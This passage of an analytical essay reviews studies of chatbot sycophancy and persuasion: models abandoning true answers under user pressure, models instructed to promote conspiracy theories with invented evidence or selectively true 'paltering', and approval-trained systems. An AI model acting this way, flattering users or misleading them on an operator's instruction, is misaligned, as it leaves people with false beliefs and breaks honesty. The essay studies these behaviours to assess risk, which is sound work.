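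This is unfortunate for users, because people push back mainly when the chatbot disagrees with them. If the chatbot is right in those cases, the user is wrong. The neighbour had no reason to object, so her conversation didn't show whether the chatbot would have kept its answer if she had.

### Hints and evidence

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer. If the tenant had pasted in a new law that cut the notice period to one month, the chatbot would have been wrong to keep saying two months. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish "unsupported yielding", in which a model gives up a right answer because the user disagrees, from "rational updating", in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence.

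The wording of a question, the order of its options and the user's stated opinion should not decide what the law is. If changing one of them changes the answer, the user could have come to believe something false by the same method, with the same facts and evidence available. That makes such changes a test of safety. (De Marez and colleagues tried both orders of the options and averaged the results. This removes the effect of order from their figures, but a real user sees only one order.)

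If a chatbot changes its answer in response to accurate new evidence, that doesn't show that its method is unsafe, because a reliable adviser would do the same. Misleading evidence may well leave the user with a false belief, but whether this makes her actual belief unsafe depends on how easily such evidence could have reached her. An experiment in which a chatbot follows an invented false document doesn't measure how easily such a document could have reached a user. The question becomes pressing when third parties plant misleading material for chatbots to find.

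Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, build the same distinction into a measure of sycophancy. They ask whether a model would still have agreed if the user had suggested the opposite, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Their score is

S = log₁₀ [P(verdict | user suggests it) ÷ P(verdict | user suggests the opposite)]

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On moral disputes taken from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to being 3.3 times as likely to give a verdict when the user suggested it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times.

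A score of zero doesn't make a chatbot's answers safe. A chatbot that told every tenant "one month" would score zero, because no hint would affect it. A persuader has to respond to evidence against a claim to have a low advocacy rate where the claim is false. Training a model to ignore users can damage this ability. Ma and colleagues trained a small Llama model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions. The trained model yielded 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when they gave it good evidence.

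Larger models show a similar connection. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggestions that contradicted their answers, half of them correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much safer in a test that varies only the user's opinion, but it also responded much less to information that should have changed its answer.

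Wanting the user's approval doesn't seem to explain why models follow hints. In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and wrong hints influenced them about as much as before. The models appear to treat the user's opinion as information, which to some extent it is. Suppose tenants who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. By Bayes' rule, a hint should then shift the margin by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4, so the model with a margin of 2.2 should become less sure but keep its answer. A shift of 3 would be reasonable only if tenants were right about 95% of the time.

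The line between irrelevant changes to the prompt and changes that add evidence isn't perfectly sharp. A user's stated opinion can deserve some weight, and a chatbot rarely has enough information to determine how much. But offering a bribe adds no evidence, and saying "I'm very sure" adds little if the user gives no reason.

### Arguing a model out of what it knows

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for commitments so central that a model would keep them even when it couldn't answer an argument against them. The five candidates were that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

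Each dialogue began with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The researchers then drew on a set of 20 challenges. Some argued that the model merely repeats its training data and so knows nothing. Others appealed to friendship and trust, exploited things the model had already conceded, or criticised its way of arguing. None offered evidence against the true claim. The researchers ran each dialogue five times and counted a model as giving way if, in at least one run, it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

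Every model gave way on at least one path. The 2025 models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship between user and model were enough for all of them. Some of the 2026 models resisted those appeals and gave way only after sceptical arguments about their knowledge and criticism of how they defended themselves.

Counting a single failure fits the strict definition of safety, but it doesn't show how often the model fails. The published results also don't separate cases where the model endorses a false claim from cases where it suspends judgement. A chatbot that says the Earth is flat might mislead someone, whereas one that declines to take a view doesn't give them a false belief. It is also debatable whether a model that suspends judgement after a sceptical argument has gone wrong in the same way as one that agrees when a friendship is at stake.

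If someone asks a chatbot what shape the Earth is and is told that it is round, their belief passes the narrow test, because the Earth could not easily have been flat. It fails the wider test only if they could easily have had one of these conversations instead and believed what the chatbot said at the end. Most people who ask the question would never demand that a chatbot prove its friendship by denying that the Earth is round.

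### Which prompts are near?

The neighbour's question about notice shows how much depends on which prompts count as near. Suppose the chatbot gives the right answer unless the user suggests one month, when it agrees 34% of the time. Suppose also that at least one argument always makes it agree, and that users believe its final answer. The 34% comes from De Marez and colleagues, and the other figures below are invented.

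| Prompts counted as near | Share that hint at one month | Share that leave the user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| What the neighbour might have typed after reading her lease | 0% | 0% |
| What she might have typed if she was half remembering | 50% | 17% |
| What tenants in general type | 10% | 3.4% |
| The worst prompt anyone could construct | Not applicable | 100% |

The chatbot and the true answer it gave her are the same in every row, but her belief can be completely safe or very unsafe depending on which prompts are considered.

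The prompts she might have typed seem to be the relevant ones for judging whether her belief is safe. They can be hard to pin down, because very small differences in wording affect some models. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. The models agreed 68% of the time when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" but only 41% of the time when the last word was "right?". Neither name is a false answer, and part of the gap may arise because "maybe" makes a weaker claim, which is easier to agree with. But the prompts differ by only one word, so a user who typed one could easily have typed the other.

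*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared users who state the opposite opinion with users who only dispute the model's answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini reversed its moral judgements by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A user who tends to state her opinions would therefore get steadier answers from Haiku, while one who tends to ask "are you sure?" would get them from GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5's reversal rate hardly changed in either case. Across the models, the effects were far larger on questions where a model's own answers were already divided, so a user with an unusually hard question may be less safe than the average suggests.

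A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know about users in general. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries, with a statement of the user's belief added. When the belief was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. That is a net figure, and more answers changed than it suggests. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". The researchers supplied the beliefs, so the results don't show how often real users hint at a wrong answer. Without that frequency, nobody can fill in the third row of the table with real numbers.

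The worst possible prompt matters most when somebody is looking for it, because an attacker who can try thousands of wordings may find one that an ordinary user would never try. For most people asking when they can move out, or what shape the Earth is, such a prompt is a remote possibility, and counting it as a near one would make almost no belief from a chatbot safe. But how remote it is depends on the person. A man who already suspects that the Moon landings were faked, and who argues with a chatbot about it every night, might easily reach the arguments that Sokol and colleagues had to design. If he happens to stop on an evening when the chatbot has convinced him that the landings were real, his belief is much less safe than that of someone who asked once and moved on.

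## A chatbot told to argue either side: varying the instructions

The man who argues with a chatbot about the Moon landings chooses what he types, but the operator (the company or person that runs the service) sets the chatbot's standing instructions, which users usually can't see. Suppose the chatbot has convinced him that the landings were real. Could it have convinced him just as easily that they were faked, if the operator had told it to?

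Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments close to this question, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned them to a written conversation with an AI model instructed to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Participants then rated their confidence again. In three experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

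One participant rated the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with made-up evidence, the rating rose to 99. The researchers then disclosed that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation. The final rating was 10.

### When the model may invent evidence

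Few participants moved that far, but average belief shifted by similar amounts in both directions. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards trained away. Among 1,092 people, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o with 814 people, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The gap between the two directions was not statistically significant in either study. The standard safeguards made almost no difference, since GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

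Participants' impressions of the model did not warn them when it was arguing for the theory. In Study 1, people who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the case against it. They also reported learning more new information and found the model more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Both groups thought the model was about equally unbiased. The results of Study 2 were similar. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that participants had picked theories they found half plausible, so a model arguing against the theory had to contradict them. However, an analysis of all four studies together reports better ratings for debunking, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

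Corrections worked well. In Study 1, the correcting conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory also had a correcting conversation, and they kept their new doubts. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correcting model had the whole transcript, including the instructions to mislead, and the researchers had already told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. People misled by a chatbot at home normally get no such warning, and no correction from a model that has seen the instructions and the conversation.

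### Is argument an asymmetric weapon?

Scott Alexander's essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) gives a reason to expect a different result. Alexander calls violence a symmetric weapon, because it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. He thinks the same of rhetoric and documentaries. A health institute can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. People who rely on symmetric weapons can therefore at best "win by coincidence". He argues that logical debate favors the side that is right, because in ideal conditions that side will have better evidence.

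The safety condition is meant to rule out that coincidence, and version B of the pharmacy chatbot is a symmetric weapon in this sense. A persuader's truth advantage is the extent to which it convinces people more easily of true claims than of false ones. Studies 1 and 2 found no truth advantage in their measure of average belief.

Alexander could reply that these conversations weren't the kind of debate he meant, in which both sides hope to learn something, respect each other, stick to the subject and can look up simple facts. Participants in the experiments had a calm, private exchange about one subject, but the chatbot was instructed to win and allowed to lie. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't help the hearer much, because an invented statistic looks just like a real one during the conversation. Alexander later worried, in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, that debate can favour the wrong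 side, for instance when the arguments for a false view are easier to grasp than the arguments against it.

The ratings showed one sign of a truth advantage. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, and the later studies also found more of these large changes after debunking. The size of the change matters for the uptake rate because someone who goes from 55 to 68 is more suspicious but hardly a believer. If only large changes count, the model in Study 1 convinced people of the truth more than twice as often as it convinced them of the falsehood.

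Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure, which may explain why their averages showed no truth advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, and a model then argued with them. Pooling 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person, the researchers estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the difference arose because people with correct answers were much harder to talk out of them when they were confident. People who consult a chatbot are often unsure too, so the truth advantage protects them least when they need it most.

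*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap. People taking a quiz for money chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. But many of them would have chosen the right answer without any help. If 71% would have, Claude increased the share of people choosing its answer by about 17 points in both cases, so it was no more persuasive when it was right. If fewer would have, part of the gap is a real truth advantage.

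An advantage for the truth is also hard to separate from an advantage for whatever the model already believes. As Jones and colleagues point out, the true answers in their experiments were also the ones the models would have given if asked neutrally. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied questions with no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They found that models won over an AI judge more often when they defended a position they had already taken consistently, although another AI rated their arguments as higher quality when they argued against it. If people respond as the AI judge did, a model with a mistaken belief would be more persuasive when arguing for that belief than against it.

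### Allowing only true claims

In Study 3, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues used standard GPT-4o again but told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, rather than allowing it to invent evidence. Promoting a theory then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 10.98.

This truth constraint hurt the case for the conspiracy theories far more than the case against them, because the case for them had relied more on falsehoods. An automated fact-checker rated 22.8% of GPT-4o's claims for the theories as false in Study 2 and 5.9% in Study 3. For its claims against them, the share fell only from 4.5% to 4.0%. Other experiments suggest that models persuade largely by supplying apparent facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when the researchers halved the length of the replies, presented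 the exchange as a debate or disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade. Only an instruction to argue without facts and evidence weakened the effect substantially. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounts for much of AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders. If people can't tell real facts from invented ones as they read, a model that is allowed to invent facts can give a false theory as much apparent support as a true one, while a model limited to true claims has less support to offer for the false theory.

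The constraint reduced the persuasive effect in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was told to promote the theory, it didn't. It often began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, the effect was 64% as large as in Study 2. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to the conversations where GPT-4o didn't promote the theory, but their averages imply that weaker arguments account for roughly half of it.

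In the conversations where GPT-4o did argue for the theory, belief still rose by about 8 points, even though nearly all its claims passed the fact-check. The researchers attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell the man who doubts the Moon landings that NASA no longer has the original data tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, without mentioning that recordings survive. The roof chatbot may have done the same if it talked about the age of the tiles and the cost of waiting but left out the slipped tile.

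The evidence for paltering is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary how much the model left out and a few false claims remained. But accuracy did surprisingly little to protect people. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3.

A test that checks a chatbot one statement at a time has trouble detecting paltering. The man's belief about the missing tapes is true and may well be safe, but his belief that the landings were faked is false, and no single statement produced it. Almost any large event has some true facts that suggest a conspiracy, so a chatbot that looks for them will find some whether or not a conspiracy took place. The man needs to know whether the chatbot would have mentioned the surviving recordings, and a fact-checker who reads only what it wrote won't notice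 that it left them out.

The truth constraint was also only a line in the instructions, so an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

### How often models argue for a false theory

In Study 4, the researchers gave four of the most capable models at the time the original instructions, with permission to invent evidence. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one model. The table shows the results when the model was told to promote the theory.

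| Model | Argued for the theory | Claims for the theory rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

When told to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. So Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories than at debunking them, while the reverse was true of Gemini. Claude raised belief the most while making about half as many false claims as the other two. This fits the idea that misleading people doesn't require much outright lying.

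GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. The people it was told to persuade ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

The second column comes close to a measured advocacy rate, because it shows how often each model argued for a claim that was nearly always false. The researchers took the measure from Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025). *It's the Thought that Counts* defines an attempt to persuade as any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, whether or not it succeeds. The measure separates the attempt from its success because an argument that fails with one person may work on another, which is also why it helps to keep the advocacy rate apart from the uptake rate.

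An AI evaluator judged each conversation from the model's first substantive reply, and its verdicts agreed with those of human coders 84% of the time. The gap between 97% and 94% therefore means little, but the gap between 88% and 21.4% is far too large to be an artefact. The figures show that a developer could build a capable model that mostly wouldn't promote a conspiracy theory. They don't show how readily today's models would do so, because newer models have since replaced all four, and Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to version 3.1 during the experiment.

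The results for GPT-5.2 also show that a truth advantage doesn't have to come from the hearer. The people who talked to it may have been no better than anyone else at spotting false arguments, but they heard few of them. Relying on the hearer looks less promising. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in whichever direction the model argued, so their trust helped false claims as much as true ones. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, but that doesn't show they had learned to tell good advice from bad.

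### Believing a theory and posting about it

People were more careful about what they would share. Before and after the conversation in Study 4, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When a model argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. It didn't change reliably with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

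In the conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on people's willingness to share a theory, although both changed belief by nearly the same amount. Some people became less willing to share a theory even though they believed it as much as before. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations when they post something that may be false. If so, the difference in sharing reflects caution more than an ability to recognise the truth.

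None of this makes the first hearer's belief safer, but it affects how many other people that hearer misleads, so a false theory may spread less than we would expect from the belief ratings alone. The posts were imaginary, and people may be less careful with real ones or with what they tell a friend.

### The facts stayed the same

Random assignment changed which side the model argued for, but not whether the participant's theory was true. The fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true.

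Suppose a participant in Study 2 was unsure about the Moon landings and GPT-4o convinced her that they were real. Her belief passes the narrow test, because the landings could not easily have been faked. It fails the wider test, because chance might have put her in the other group, where she could have come to believe the opposite by the same method. The experiments are good evidence about what could have happened in the other group but, like reruns with a different seed, they can't show what GPT-4o would have told her if the landings had been faked.

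This limit applies to debunking too. A chatbot told to argue against every conspiracy theory would be right about most of them, since most are false. But in the summer of 1972, it would have argued that the White House was not covering up its involvement in the Watergate break-in. Like Novak with his brains in vats, it can produce true beliefs without responding to the facts. The experiments included too few true theories to show whether the models would have refused to debunk them.

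Jones and colleagues come a little closer to varying the facts, because their models argued for true answers to some questions and false answers to others. But each question still had one fixed answer. When told to use only accurate claims, GPT-4o sometimes abandoned a theory because the facts didn't support it. This may be the best available evidence that a model's arguments can depend on the facts.

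### Could the instructions easily have been different?

In the experiments, the opposite instruction was as near as it could be, because chance decided between the two. Outside them, its nearness depends on the operator. Let q be the share of nearby situations in which the operator has told the chatbot to promote a false claim, c the rate at which it complies, and b the rate at which it would argue for the claim without being told to. Then

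advocacy rate = q × c + (1 − q) × b

For popular chatbots without such instructions, b seems to be fairly low, at least for well-known falsehoods. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that these chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. If b is zero and q is one half, as in the experiments, the advocacy rate is 48.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.7% for GPT-5.2. If q is 1 in 100, the rates are about 1% and 0.2%.

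The developer largely determines c by how it trains the model, and the operator determines q. The hearer controls neither and can only choose which service to use, usually without seeing its instructions. A low c is especially valuable to her because it protects her even if she has misjudged the operator. With GPT-5.2, an operator who wanted to promote a false theory would mostly have failed.

The size of q varies a great deal. If someone picks a chatbot from a long list of customised ones, some built to promote a cause, she could easily have picked one with the opposite instructions. She is like Tom, who took a thermometer at random from a box. A patient who always uses her hospital's chatbot is in a better position, particularly if the hospital publishes the chatbot's instructions and several people have to approve any change to them. Cases like the pharmacy that nearly signed a sponsorship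 deal fall in between, since the instructions could easily have changed without the customer noticing.

The reason the operator would have given different instructions also matters. Suppose a health agency tells its chatbot to argue against a rumour that a vaccine causes seizures, because large trials found no such effect. If the trials had found one, the agency would have told the chatbot to warn people. If the trials could easily have gone the other way, the agency might easily have given the opposite instruction, but the facts would have been different too, so the chatbot wouldn't have misled anyone. The vaccine's manufacturer might give its own chatbot the same instruction, but keep it whatever the trials found.

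## An adviser that is always wrong: whether listeners notice

A user who can't see a chatbot's instructions may still be safe if she would see through a false argument, because the advocacy rate doesn't matter when the uptake rate is zero. Jones and colleagues measured how well people see through such arguments. They told a model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie, and it argued for nearly every false answer they gave it. People then had several chances to discover that its advice was bad.

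### Four conversations, then a fifth

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). They got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and answered them again. The instructions called the model "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct.

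In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they could learn the adviser's track record. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with every student about a question the student had been unsure of, and it was right about half the time.

Students switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. So the students learned from the adviser's record, but the adviser still influenced them considerably after four errors in a row. In the final conversation, they accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, a difference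 that was not statistically significant.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no difference, and about nine in ten students in every group accepted its final answer.

These students had little reason to hold on to answers they were unsure about. Experiment 3, with 420 students, therefore ended with a conversation about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. In that conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every success meant talking a student out of a true belief. With feedback, the adviser that had always been right until then succeeded 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, not a significant difference.

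| Final conversation | Right in all four earlier | Right in two | Wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure students, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct students, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct students, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

About half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a line stating which answer the AI assistant recommended. These hints succeeded 17% of the time in the final round, compared with 42% for conversations. But students who got feedback learned from the hints' record too, following good hints 25% of the time and bad ones 6%. They seem to have judged the adviser by its record, much as they would a thermometer, and conversation added persuasive force beyond that.

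### Rejecting a claim but still trusting the speaker

The truth had an advantage in some conversations, mainly when people were confident. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the figures were 81% and 48%. The truth had no such advantage when students received only bare hints, which suggests that they found the weaknesses in a false answer by discussing it.

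So people do reject some falsehoods, but they still accepted about half of them in these conversations. A hearer also can't use her confidence to judge when to resist, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Students who said they knew more about a subject answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

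More surprisingly, rejecting the adviser's false claims didn't make students trust it less. Without feedback, those who had heard four false arguments followed its final advice as often as those who had heard four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This is a serious weakness under the wider test of safety, because someone who rejects one false claim may be just as likely to accept the next.

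The students' opinions of the adviser reflected its errors more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but accepted its final answer 61% of the time. Even without feedback, students in Experiment 2 judged that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one.

The students couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong, though. In Experiment 1, those who had seen it fail four times rated the chance that it was making errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. The difference matters because an adviser that makes mistakes about physics puzzles may still be reliable about train times, but one instructed to mislead could be wrong about anything its operator chooses.

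### Human advisers

Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the early conversations. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. When the two disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded the person 83% of the time and the human adviser 50%.

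A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, the AI succeeded 90% of the time after being right in all four earlier ones and 55% after being right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. One likely reason is that the humans often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Feedback might show that such an adviser had been right, but it wouldn't improve the explanation.

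People were also worse at persuading others of false answers. In the final conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. GPT-5's gap was not quite significant, and the experiment did not establish that it was smaller than the human gap. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time with false answers that they had rejected themselves at the start. If this holds more generally, people are partly protected because others find it hard to lie convincingly. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4.5 abandoned 4.6% of the false answers it had to defend on the questions that Experiment 4 reused. GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations.

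The human advisers were ordinary participants, so GPT-5's lead doesn't show that people prefer AI to experts. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revising their forecasts moved 41% of the way towards a personal AI's recommendation and 44% of the way towards a human expert's.

People may also trust AI more without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated ChatGPT-5.5 as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but gave about the same amount whether they had talked to ChatGPT, a human or nobody. However, when AI and human advisers named a sum, they suggested almost the same amount, about £36 on average. The experiment therefore can't show whom participants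 would have followed if the advice had differed.

### Paying people to be right

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, and they chose questions that people tend to get wrong. All participants in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without it comes only from students talking to GPT-4.5 in a single session.

Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for right answers and warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.2 points higher when the model argued for right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders, who were also paid to succeed, raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

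The quiz takers became warier of Claude. Its success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. After people had confidently kept a right answer despite its arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of this gap may be because people who resist once are harder to persuade in general. But the same comparison showed no drop for human persuaders, so some people probably learned to distrust Claude. The students without feedback had not learned to distrust GPT-4.5.

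Financial incentives helped less in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always say "I don't know". The AI advice available to them was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, access to the advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1% and the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, those with access to the advice got 17% right but still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. In another experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, and the effect was just as strong. The advice therefore gave false beliefs to some people who would otherwise have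 had no belief about the answer.

An adviser that is usually wrong is easier to learn about than one that is sometimes right. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied the harder case in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved seven problems with tempting wrong answers and could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had set to give right or wrong answers at random. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

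In a later experiment, participants in one group earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been correct. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a control group that got neither money nor feedback, and followed slightly more of the assistant's right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). At these rates, if the assistant were right half the time, 62% of the answers the first group took from it would be true, compared with 52% for the control group. Shaw and Nave didn't test money and feedback separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from feedback.

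Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* that deceptive explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model, changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. People found the deceptive explanations less credible when they didn't logically support their conclusions, so a false claim with a well-constructed argument is probably harder for people to reject.

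### What feedback adds

Feedback can protect a hearer by correcting the belief she has just formed, as Frank would have corrected Sonny about the milk, or by changing how much she trusts the adviser next time. In Experiment 3, feedback on the always-wrong adviser cut its success rate in the final conversation from 48% to 21%. Because the adviser argued for a falsehood nearly every time, roughly the same percentages of hearers were misled.

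The second kind of protection works only if the adviser's record is a good guide to its next answer. In the same experiment, accurate feedback made students easier to mislead. Those who had seen the always-right adviser proved correct four times gave up a true belief 67% of the time when it then argued for a falsehood, compared with 38% for students who had talked to the same adviser without feedback. An operator could exploit this by making a chatbot accurate on questions that users can check and misleading on those they can't.

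Distrust can be just as indiscriminate. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser's record reduced its influence on students' confidence at least as much when its final answer was true as when it was false. A hearer who learns to ignore such an adviser is no longer misled by it, but she also misses anything true it might tell her.

The feedback in these experiments was valuable because it depended on the facts. If the water in the pool had risen, the answer key would have shown it, whatever the adviser had argued. Everyday feedback often doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. If the homeowner buys the new roof that the chatbot recommended, the damp will stop even if the only fault was one slipped tile. She would then take an unnecessary purchase as proof of good advice and might trust the chatbot more next time. A pharmacy customer who avoids taking two drugs together because a chatbot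 called the combination dangerous never finds out whether it was safe.

When a chatbot's code doesn't work, a programmer who runs it often finds out within seconds. She might therefore form safe beliefs about code and unsafe ones about her roof, even if she asked the same chatbot about both. To get comparable feedback on the roof, she would need a surveyor to inspect it before she ordered a new one.

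## A system rewarded for approval: varying the incentives

If the homeowner buys a new roof and gives the chatbot a thumbs-up once the damp stops, her rating may train the chatbot. It would then become slightly more likely to recommend a new roof to the next person with a slipped tile.

Training on approval rewards whatever people like, which is often the truth. On questions where people approve of the true answer, a chatbot trained this way will be accurate, and tests on those questions will reveal no problem. Whether its users' beliefs are safe depends on what it would have said if the truth had been unwelcome, or if a false answer had looked just as good. A change in the facts would be enough to make it mislead someone, even if its incentives stayed the same.

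### How approval changes a policy

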